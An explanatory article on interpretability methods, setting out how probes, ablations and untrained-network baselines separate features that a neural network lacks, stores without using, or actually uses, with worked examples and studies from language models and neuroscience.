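# Features a neural network represents but does not use, and features it never formed: how to tell them apart

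## Absent, unused and used features, and why observation cannot separate them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. People choose the procedure and the data, but nobody chooses what the weights compute between input and output. Interpretability researchers try to work that out by looking inside the network. One of their basic questions is whether a network keeps track of a particular property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural (in a language model) or how many objects a picture contains (in an image model), and whether doing so affects the output.

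If a network's output never depends on a certain property, training may never have produced a feature for it, meaning an internal state that tracks the property. Alternatively, the feature may exist but nothing later in the computation uses it. These two cases look the same from outside, but the difference matters to an engineer who wants the network to start responding to the property. Retraining the network's last step may be enough if the feature exists, but probably won't be if it doesn't. Trying to change the network's behaviour by deleting the feature would fail in either case.

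### Activations, probes and interventions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The numbers a network computes on a particular input are its activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. A layer with 4,096 units yields 4,096 activations, which we can picture as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units. Researchers look for features among directions as well as single units because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

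Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which carries information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream instead of replacing it:

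stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

After many layers, the residual stream equals the token's original encoding plus the sum of everything the layers have written. What an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a feature can remain there, unused, many layers after the last component that read it.

The usual tool for finding a feature is a probe, a small classifier or regression. A researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations without changing the network's weights. If the probe beats chance on new inputs, the property is decodable at that layer, but this does not show whether any later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues list other ways a probe's success can mislead. The probe may detect something correlated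 with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Some of that information passes straight through from the input even when the weights are random, so some studies train the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

To find out about use, researchers interfere with the computation and watch the output. Ablation removes something: a component, a connection or a single direction. To remove a direction w from a vector of activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

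h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher can save a layer's activation while the network processes a sentence with a plural subject, then insert it while the network processes the same sentence with a singular subject. If the predicted verb becomes plural, something in the inserted activation carries information about grammatical number to the output. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

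Barez and colleagues point out that if ablating a feature leaves the output unchanged, this does not prove that the network wasn't using the feature, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Interventions can also produce effects that do not occur when the network runs normally.

### Two questions, four cases

A probe tests whether a direction in the activations varies with the property, and an intervention tests whether moving the activations along that direction changes the output. The two results can occur in any combination, which gives four cases.

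| | Moving it changes the output | Moving it leaves the output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies with the property** | Candidate for use | Causally disconnected |
| **Does not vary with the property** | Dormant | Neither |

A probe tests only whether a direction tracks the property (its row), and an intervention tests only whether changing the direction affects the output (its column). A causally disconnected direction may track the property perfectly and still have no effect, because no later computation uses it. A dormant direction does not vary with the property, but changing it would change the output. A successful steering experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that a network normally relies on a direction, because steering works just as well on a dormant one.

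A feature counts as used when changing its internal value, with the rest held fixed, changes the output on the inputs in question. The top left cell has the more cautious label "candidate for use" because a direction is a mixture, and the part of it that varies with the property may not be the part that changes the output.

### Three networks that look the same

Take a network that receives a picture of a traffic light and outputs 1 for stop and 0 for go. Let *a* be the colour of the light (1 for red, 0 for green) and *z* the position of the lit lamp (1 for top, 0 for bottom). The network has two internal units, and training could have left it in any of these conditions:

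- Network A stores (*a*, 0) and outputs *a*.
- Network B stores (*a*, *z*) and outputs *a*.
- Network C stores (*a*, *z*) and outputs *z*.

The position feature is absent in A, unused in B and used in C. Because there are only four possible inputs, we can write out everything the three networks do.

| Input (*a*, *z*) | A: stored, output | B: stored, output | C: stored, output |
|---|---|---|---|
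| (0, 0) | (0, 0), 0 | (0, 0), 0 | (0, 0), 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0), 1 | (1, 1), 1 | (1, 1), 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0), 1 | (1, 0), 1 | (1, 0), 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0), 0 | (0, 1), 0 | (0, 1), 1 |

A and B give the same output on every row, so no behavioural test, however long, will tell them apart. No probe will distinguish B from C, because they have the same activations on every row.

If the data include only ordinary traffic lights, where red is always on top and *z* = *a*, only the first two rows remain and all three networks give the same outputs. A probe for position also succeeds on all three, even on A, which has no unit for position. The probe can read the colour from A's first unit, and in these data colour determines position.

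Overwriting the second unit distinguishes C from A and B. If we show each network a red light, (1, 1), and set the second unit to 0, A and B still output 1, while C switches to 0. The test works with ordinary traffic lights because the intervention creates a mismatch inside the network that never occurs in the data.

It cannot separate A from B, because neither reads its second unit. Direct inspection shows that on ordinary lights the second unit stays at 0 in A and moves in B. But B's second unit could be a spare copy of the colour. Testing this requires inputs where *a* and *z* differ, such as a light mounted upside down. When colour and position vary independently, a probe for position does no better than chance on A, which stores (1, 0) and (1, 1) identically, and makes no mistakes on B.

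A fourth network, D, illustrates the dormant case. Like A, it stores (*a*, 0), but it outputs the sum of its two units. Since the second unit is always 0, D matches A in activations and output on every input, including upside-down lights. Only an intervention reveals the difference. If the second unit is set to 1 on a green light with the lower lamp lit, A still outputs 0, but D outputs 1.

Su and Zhang (2026) generalize these distinctions in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. Activations encode a quantity if they share information with it, even if nobody can do anything with that information. The quantity is decodable relative to a family of probes and a tolerated error. A classifier uses the quantity if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. To prove that decodability does not imply use, they give an example that is essentially network B. Its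 activations hold two independent quantities, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe reads M without error from the first coordinate, but changing M never changes the classification.

A second proof shows that a probe can fail even when the activation carries information about its target. Let M follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the network store only M². The activation then carries the size of M but not its sign. Guessing 0 every time gives a mean squared error of 1, and no probe of any kind can do better.

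So a failed probe does not establish absence. Su and Zhang distinguish three possible explanations: the activations lack the signal, the probe is too weak, or the sample is too small. Their own experiment illustrates the problem of a small sample. They used AeroIntent, a benchmark in which models classify a drone's intent from short video clips, and probed image models for the drone's radial velocity, the rate at which its distance changes. The largest positive correlation from any of their multi-feature probes was 0.080. With the clips they had, a correlation would have had to be about 0.599 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore hardly evidence for or against the models representing radial velocity.

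### Unused on which inputs, for which output, and where

A claim that a feature is "unused" must specify a set of inputs, an output and a location in the network, because changing any of them can change whether the claim is true.

Whether a feature appears to be used can depend on which inputs are tested, as a small variation on the traffic light example shows. Suppose a network stores *a* and *z* in two units and outputs their product. When *a* is 0, overwriting the second unit does not change the output, so a researcher who tested only such inputs would call *z* unused. But when *a* is 1, *z* alone determines the output.

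A property can be readable throughout a network but influence the output from only one stretch of layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe with access to all 4,096 activations at the last input token could distinguish the study's tasks at every layer, apparently from surface wording such as "true", "false", "and" and "or". Interventions had only a local effect, with a hub at layer 5. A probe confined to a single axis identified layers 0 to 15, a range that includes the hub, but it could not single out the hub or show whether an intervention would work. In one pathway of a second model, BAGEL, the property was decodable only in certain layers, and moving the activations along the single axis had no effect on the output.

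The choice of output is easier to overlook. Most studies use the network's current answer. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) instead uses the network's response to a perturbation of its training, and examines whether internal information helps to match two checkpoints (saved states of a network in training) that will respond alike. A feature with no effect on the current answer could still affect that response, so anyone who calls a feature "present but not used" has to specify the outcome they mean.

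### Harding's three criteria

Machine-learning papers often call any vector of activations a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns their requirements into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property on a particular input. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions, and expects representation to come in degrees.

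The information criterion calls for a successful probe. The reasoning runs through mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for confident wrong predictions, cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the mutual information is high. The mutual information may still be high when a probe's loss is high, because a better probe might exist.

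To show that a system uses information about a property, Harding requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse on the task, the system was using the information. The first condition is needed because the rest of the network may use the property in a form that one particular probe misses, so erasing only what that probe finds could leave the output intact and make a used feature look unused. The second is needed because erasing one property can damage another. Harding imagines a language model filling in the verb in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, the model stops preferring "waves" to "wave", and the researcher concludes that it had been using grammatical number. But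 the same operation may have scrambled the model's parse of the sentence, which would produce the same result.

Misrepresentation can be tested separately. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We can test this by shifting the activations towards "noun", leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the judgement improves. This differs from the case where the model has no feature for part of speech, because the activations would then contain no information about it to correct.

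Harding's test for use fails on ordinary traffic lights. The intervention has to wipe out position and preserve colour. When the two always coincide, every probe for one is also a probe for the other, so no intervention can do both, and more data of the same kind would not help. A careless researcher who erased the first unit of network A would see the output change and might conclude that A uses position.

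Removing a feature can also change a network's output without making it worse. A network that relies on a misleading cue, for example, can do better once the cue is gone. Harding's wording requires a decline in performance, so it would not count this as use. Counting any change in the output as use seems the better standard for deciding whether a feature is connected at all.

### The same problem in neuroscience

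Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did. Since the early 2000s they have trained classifiers on brain scans to predict what a person is looking at, much as one trains a probe. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues against a common inference from such results, which it names the "decoder's dictum". The dictum holds that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. But a linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. This is true despite the simplicity of linear classifiers, which had reassured the dictum's defenders because such classifiers resemble what a single downstream neuron could do.

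In one study, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. A failure to decode a feature can also mislead. In macaques, researchers could not use scans of certain face-sensitive regions to decode whose face the animal was seeing, but recordings from single neurons in the same regions showed that the information was strongly present.

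Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, mapped which decodable information in the brain also predicts behaviour. They used two sets of brain scans, each from 15 people who had viewed pictures of objects, with 92 pictures in the first set and 118 in the second. At each location in the brain, they trained a linear classifier to separate categories such as animate and inanimate objects, then measured how far each picture's activity pattern lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain uses similar information to make the decision, pictures far from the boundary should be easy to categorise, and people should respond to them quickly. Reaction times came from separate groups of 50 online participants for each categorisation task.

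| Distinction | Voxels where decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first data set | 11,745 | 6,410 (animate pictures only) |
| Animate or inanimate, second data set | 8,824 | 2,015 (animate pictures only) |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 (faces only) |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

Information about animacy was decodable along the whole ventral visual stream, the pathway for object recognition, but it predicted reaction times in only part of it, most strongly towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex. Nearly five thousand voxels (the small cubes of brain tissue that make up a scan) carried decodable information about the distinction between humans and animals, but none predicted behaviour.

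This is indirect evidence about use. The people in the scanner were not categorising anything, and Grootswagers and colleagues state that a correlation with reaction time does not imply a causal link. Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging*, show why with the diagram X₂ ← X₁ → R. One brain state, X₁, causes both a response, R, and a second brain state, X₂. X₂ then varies with R and may predict it well, but changing X₂ would not change R. Network B's second unit corresponds to X₂ on ordinary traffic lights, where it predicts the output perfectly but contributes nothing to it.

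Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, apply this lesson to artificial networks. They distinguish represented information, meaning everything decodable from an internal state, from computationally implicated information, the part that downstream computation uses. They advise selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. This is far easier in an artificial network than in a brain, because a researcher can overwrite any unit on any input and run the same input again.

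Even a clear effect shows only that a component matters, not what it does. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one of the birds' song regions disrupts singing at once, whereas permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The immediate effect comes partly from the shock to the circuits downstream, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on the region.

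## Sentence encoders that store a property their task never needs

Network B in the traffic-light example stores the position of the lamp and never uses it, but only because we designed it that way. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether ordinary training also leaves unneeded features in a network. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, they made a property of sentences useless for a task, trained networks on the task, and checked whether a probe could still read the property.

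The task was natural language inference, which means predicting whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Each network used one of four sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The simplest, CBOW, adds up the vectors of the words. The other three were versions of the BiLSTM, which processes a sentence word by word in both directions and updates a running state at each word. One version kept the last state, one averaged all the states, and one took the largest value in each dimension across the states. A small classifier then compared the two sentence vectors to predict the answer.

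### Control datasets

Tense can matter for inference. "She lived in Rome" does not imply "She lives in Rome", so tracking tense can help an encoder trained on ordinary sentence pairs. Ravichander and colleagues started from MultiNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They call this a control dataset, because tense is the same in every pair and so cannot help predict the right answer. They built two more, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular direct objects (43,178 pairs).

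A smaller training set might weaken an encoder by itself, so they trained comparison encoders on ordinary MultiNLI data cut to the same size. They then probed both sets of encoders with sentences that included both values of the property, so that guessing would score 50%. The words carrying the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, which meant that the probe could not succeed by memorising past-tense verbs. For the BiLSTM that averages its states, the probe's accuracy was almost the same either way:

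| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary data | Encoder trained on control data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four encoders and three properties, the largest drop was 2.6 percentage points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the probe did slightly better on the control-trained encoder.

The filter probably left some variation in tense, because it checked only main verbs and relied on an automatic parser whose tense labels matched those of an established probing benchmark for 89% of sentences. But if the encoders stored tense because it was useful, removing most of that usefulness should have lowered the probe's accuracy by more than a tenth of a point.

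A control dataset changes the data the network learns from. The random-label control instead measures how much the probe can memorise, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*.

### What the encoders inherited

Each encoder began with GloVe vectors, which an earlier algorithm had computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. Those vectors may already distinguish "walked" from "walks" before the encoder is trained on inference.

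When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging BiLSTM on the full MultiNLI data, starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The pretrained vectors had accounted for about two thirds of the probe's margin over guessing. Accuracy fell less for subject number (76.5% to 67.7%) and object number (72.3% to 63.9%).

They then repeated the control comparison with random starting vectors. The tense probe scored 63.8% on the encoder trained on ordinary data and 63.1% on the one trained on past-tense pairs. So even without the inherited vectors, the probe did about as well whether or not the task could use tense.

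It is less clear that training on inference produced the remaining signal. Ravichander and colleagues did not probe an untrained encoder. Words such as "yesterday" occur more often with one tense than another, and any encoder that gives different words different vectors, even random ones, will preserve some of that information. The 63% accuracy could come from these word differences, even if the encoder never formed a feature for tense.

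Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared trained image networks with untrained ones. They trained networks to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, while the other properties varied independently of the answer. All three properties were decodable before training. Training made the relevant property easier to decode and the irrelevant ones harder, but the irrelevant ones could still be decoded above chance. An unneeded feature in a trained network may therefore have been present before training and only partly removed by it.

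Transformers usually start with much more than pretrained word vectors. BERT, for example, learns from large amounts of general text before it is adapted to a task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that BERT kept most of its linguistic features after further training on MultiNLI. A probe on a fine-tuned model may therefore reveal more about the original training than about the task.

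### A property that is pure noise

It is hard to be certain that a property of real sentences is useless for a task, so Ravichander and colleagues invented a task with a known rule. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters *a* and *b*, up to 30 letters long, and the premise "entails" the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. For example, *abba* entails *aab* but not *bab*. They then inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The *c* never affects the right answer, so *abcba* still entails *aab*.

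A BiLSTM with 200 units learned the rule perfectly from 20,000 pairs. A probe on its final state could still tell whether a string contained a *c* 90.3% of the time, against 50.2% for guessing. The probe scored 100% on another version of the data, in which both strings contained a *c* exactly when the answer was "entailed", so the letter alone was enough to predict the answer. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a property is noise or a complete solution to the task.

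The network stores noise because a BiLSTM updates its state at every letter, so a *c* affects the final state. If that effect causes no wrong answers, training does not push the network to remove it. Encoders with between 10 and 600 units did the task about equally well, but *c* was less decodable in the smaller ones, which have less room for irrelevant information. Making the probe larger did not consistently raise the probe's accuracy.

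They also tried to remove *c* from the encoder. During training, a second classifier learned to detect *c* while the encoder was trained to make that classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy ended between 39% and 49%, no better than guessing. But the encoder still represented *c*, since a new classifier trained on the finished encoder detected it at least 94.5% of the time at every strength of suppression they tried.

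### Why "not needed" does not mean "ignored"

These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task does not require. They do not show that a particular trained network ignores it, and for the control datasets there is a simple reason. Suppose the final classifier computes its score for "entailed" as

score = u·x + w·t + b

where t is 1 for past tense and 0 for present, x contains everything else, and u, w and b are learned. If every training sentence is in the past tense, t is always 1 and the score is u·x + (w + b). The data constrain the sum w + b but not w itself. A network with w = 0 and b = 3 gives the same scores in training as one with w = 3 and b = 0. If we overwrite t with 0, the first network's score stays the same and the second's falls by 3. The second network uses tense, although its task never needed it.

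The letter *c* is a different case because it varies independently of the answer. If it often influenced the network's decision, the network would make mistakes, so perfect accuracy makes a large influence unlikely. But that evidence comes from the network's behaviour, and the probe adds nothing to it. The inference encoders were right only about 65% of the time, so an irrelevant property could have affected many of their answers.

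Encoders trained on ordinary data may well use tense, and the result does not show otherwise. Ravichander and colleagues conclude only that probes should not be used to identify what a network relies on. They suggest interventions as a promising alternative, such as the one in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the task.

A claim that a feature is "encoded but unused" can also be wrong because the network does not encode the feature. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests to a human reader that Larry stopped it in some unusual way, whereas "Larry stopped the car" does not. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports probes that separated these two kinds of sentence with at least 96.7% accuracy at every layer tested, but the probes had mostly picked up sentence structure. Probes were also 87.5%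 to 97.5% accurate at separating the plain sentences from ones like "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which have a similar structure to the "caused" sentences but carry no such suggestion. The apparent gap between encoding and use was therefore an artifact.

### Readable syntax and grammatical behaviour in 32 language models

Even if a probe cannot show that a given network uses a feature, its accuracy might still indicate which networks handle grammar well. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, analysed 147 studies that used probes, so there are many results to draw on. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe accuracy indicates grammatical ability across 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters.

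The behavioural measure was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is grammatical and the same sentence with "aggravates" is not. A model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

To measure what was readable inside the models, they trained probes to recover each sentence's parse tree, a diagram that links every word to the word it depends on. Their main tool, the structural probe, learns a matrix B that makes

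‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations at the two words. Its score is the share of the tree's links that can be rebuilt from these distances. A second probe replaces B with a rotation and a rescaling, and a third predicts which word each word depends on. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line predicting BLiMP accuracy from probe score, with one data point per model.

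| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal (rotation and rescaling) | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation between models the probe score explains, with a correction that can push it below zero. None of the three relationships is statistically significant. The structural probe's slope corresponds to 1.3 points more accuracy on BLiMP for every 10 percentage points more of the tree recovered. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 32 models. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relationship remains possible.

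Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only one, agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relationship with any of the syntax probes. That may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, for no obvious reason. For agreement between subject and verb, where the parse tree ought to matter, all three slopes were slightly negative.

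Agarwal and colleagues also examined individual links between words. A model must link the verb to "prints", not "vase", to choose "aggravate" over "aggravates". On three of four difficult test sets, the structural probe's success at finding that link matched the model's success in choosing the right verb form only about 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

These are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. All 32 models might use the syntax that the probes found and differ in accuracy for other reasons. The result may also not extend to other properties or other measures of readability. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models' predictions tended to follow a property more closely when it was easier to extract.

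A parse tree may also be the wrong thing to look for, since the benchmark only tests whether a model can tell which sentence is grammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from scrambled ones. On English grammar tests, the probes did better than the models' sentence probabilities, and the two sets of scores correlated only weakly. A probe trained on English also worked in Swedish. In Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for sentence probability.

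When a probe detects grammaticality better than sentence probabilities do, the model may still be using all the grammar it represents. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is, so it would be a noisy measure of grammaticality even if a grammaticality feature strongly influenced it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) compared a very simple probe with sentence probabilities in 25 models. The probe did up to 6.9 percentage points better in larger models, but up to 13.4 points worse in small ones, whose outputs reflected grammatical distinctions that the probe missed.

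Interventions give more direct evidence of a gap between what can be read from a model and what influences its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested both in four models, using directions that link a concept to its broader category. In two Llama models, the directions generally scored well on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often readable, but editing the activations along the same directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

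## Machine-fault detection: comparing a probe with an untrained network

The sentence-encoder experiments lacked a comparison with an untrained network. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial robots, makes that comparison for a language model.

Its 69,691 questions come with recordings from robot arms that move objects, drive screws and insert pegs. Each recording appears in the prompt as numbers from sensors, such as joint positions and forces. In many recordings, the researchers deliberately caused a fault, for example by putting a block of foam in the robot's path. The hardest questions ask for a diagnosis and a repair, and the best of the six language models tested earned only 21.5% of the marks on these.

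A model that gives the wrong diagnosis may have no feature for the fault, or may have one that its answer does not reflect. To find out which, FactoryBench probed Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. The study ran the model on the benchmark's prompts, saved the residual stream at every layer, and trained linear probes to predict whether a machine recording contained a fault and, if so, which of six common faults it was. It also asked the model both questions directly.

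For comparison, the same kind of probe was trained on a network with Qwen3-4B's architecture but random weights, and, without a network, on simple statistics of each sensor channel, such as its mean and maximum.

| Accuracy | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on the untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on raw signal statistics | 0.83 | 0.30 |
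| Qwen3-4B's own answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.17 |

### Two readings of the same pattern

Qwen3-4B classified every recording as anomalous. About three in eight contained a fault, so it scored 0.37, while always answering "no" would have scored 0.63. FactoryBench calls this a read-out failure, because a probe can find the information but the model's answers do not reflect it.

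FactoryBench calls the result for fault type a representational gap. Over three random splits of the data, the trained and untrained networks both averaged 0.45, and their accuracies were similar at every depth. It concludes that pretraining gave the model no linear representation of fault type beyond what random weights provide.

The two results are more alike than these labels suggest, because in both cases the untrained network did as well as the trained one. Neither probe score is therefore evidence that training formed a feature. An engineer could train a better readout for fault presence on Qwen3-4B's activations, but could train it on the sensor statistics instead, without using the model.

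The fault information may still have influenced the model even though it always answered "yes". The model may have given "yes" a higher probability on faulty recordings than on healthy ones, with "yes" still the more likely answer on both.

The evidence that training added nothing is also fairly weak, because the test sets had only 151 items for fault presence and 61 for fault type. With 61 items, an accuracy near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.13. A modest gain would be hard to detect with so little data, though FactoryBench interprets the overlap between the two networks' results as showing no learned gain.

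The probes may have picked up more than sensor readings. A probe for fault presence scored 0.71 on the embedding of the prompt's last token, before the first layer. That embedding depends only on the token itself, because attention has not yet brought in information from the recording. The excess over 0.63 could be due to chance, or the prompts could be worded differently for faulty and healthy recordings. Some of the benchmark's questions name the fault.

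### What training adds

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between information that a probe can decode from a model and emergent information, which pretraining put there. A probe's accuracy on the trained network is evidence of a learned feature only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture.

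Training can add very little to a probe's score even when it has changed the network greatly. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, which designs drug molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical reactions. Linear probes explained 58.6% of the variation in drug-likeness from the trained network's activations and 58.1% from an untrained network's. Training added no more than 0.036 to the probe's score for any of the eleven properties they tested. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules. The properties follow directly from a molecule's structure, which is the network's input, so the probes could not detect what training had achieved.

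One untrained network may be unusually good or bad by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore compares each trained model with 100 randomised ones and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not significantly beat the randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the randomised networks only at the middle layers.

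A third test, on where places are in the world, found something that training had added. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings of the language model Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers did clearly better. Randomising the embeddings as well would have measured the contribution of all of the training, rather than just that of the layers above the embeddings.

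### Why random weights make so much readable

Random weights scramble the input but erase little of it, so a probe with enough training data can often recover the relevant information. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested this on LSTMs, the components of BiLSTMs. Probes on an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model at identifying parts of speech, and within 8 points on a more detailed grammatical task. The untrained network preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained one, which suggests that the probe had memorised combinations of words and their tags. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probes' training data to 1%, probes on the untrained network did worse than those on every trained model.

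A random layer also computes new properties, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved. Their layer takes a list of inputs b₁, b₂, …, each either 0 or 1, and its unit i outputs

ReLU(wᵢ₁b₁ + wᵢ₂b₂ + …)

where the weights are random draws from a normal distribution and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we want to know whether b₁ and b₂ are both 1, the logical AND of the two. We can sort the units into those whose weights for b₁ and b₂ have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs, then subtract the second group's average output from the first's. If the weights have variance 1 and all other inputs are 0, a wide layer gives these averages:

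| b₁, b₂ | Same-sign units | Opposite-sign units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only one input is on, only one weight matters, and the two groups behave alike. When both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Dividing the difference between the groups by 0.47 gives the AND. This calculation is a weighted sum of the units, so a linear probe can do it.

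The same units work for every other pair of inputs, because each pair divides the units into different groups. A layer with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide random layer almost certainly makes the ANDs of all pairs readable at once, provided only a few inputs are on at a time. The error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of units.

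They suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) could probe language models for arbitrary XORs, which are true when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from the two raw inputs alone, but it can if their AND is also available, because the XOR equals b₁ + b₂ − 2(b₁ AND b₂). A probe may therefore find an XOR even if training never built a feature for it and nothing later in the network uses it.

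The theorem illustrates how this can happen but does not predict FactoryBench's numbers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the readout uses the known signs of the weights, whereas a real probe has to learn from examples. The theorem also assumes that inputs are sparse lists of zeros and ones, which sensor readings are not. On fault type, the untrained network may have beaten the raw statistics partly because it received the whole prompt instead of a summary of each channel.

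Some features that researchers find in trained networks do not appear in untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of individual dimensions instead of training probes on all of them. Of 175 candidate features, none passed the paper's threshold in untrained versions of two language models, and 11 passed in an untrained version of a third.

### What other baselines rule out

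The untrained network is one of four standard comparisons, and each checks for a different way in which a probe's score can mislead.

| Comparison | What the probe receives | What a matching score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Activations from the same architecture with random weights | Training was not needed to make the property decodable |
| Raw input | The data, or simple statistics of it | No network was needed |
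| Shuffled labels | The real activations with the labels mixed up | The evaluation is flawed, or guessing the commonest label does as well |
| Control task | The real activations with one random label for each word | The probe may have memorised its answers |

A probe that passes one of these tests may still fail another. In FactoryBench, shuffling the labels lowered the accuracy of the probe for fault presence by 0.34, so the probe was finding a real pattern, but the untrained network contained the same pattern. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a similar case with comparisons between numbers. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56, but probes on an untrained model reached 0.86 to 0.89. The probes on the untrained model probably learned a value for each number from its token, without the model comparing anything.

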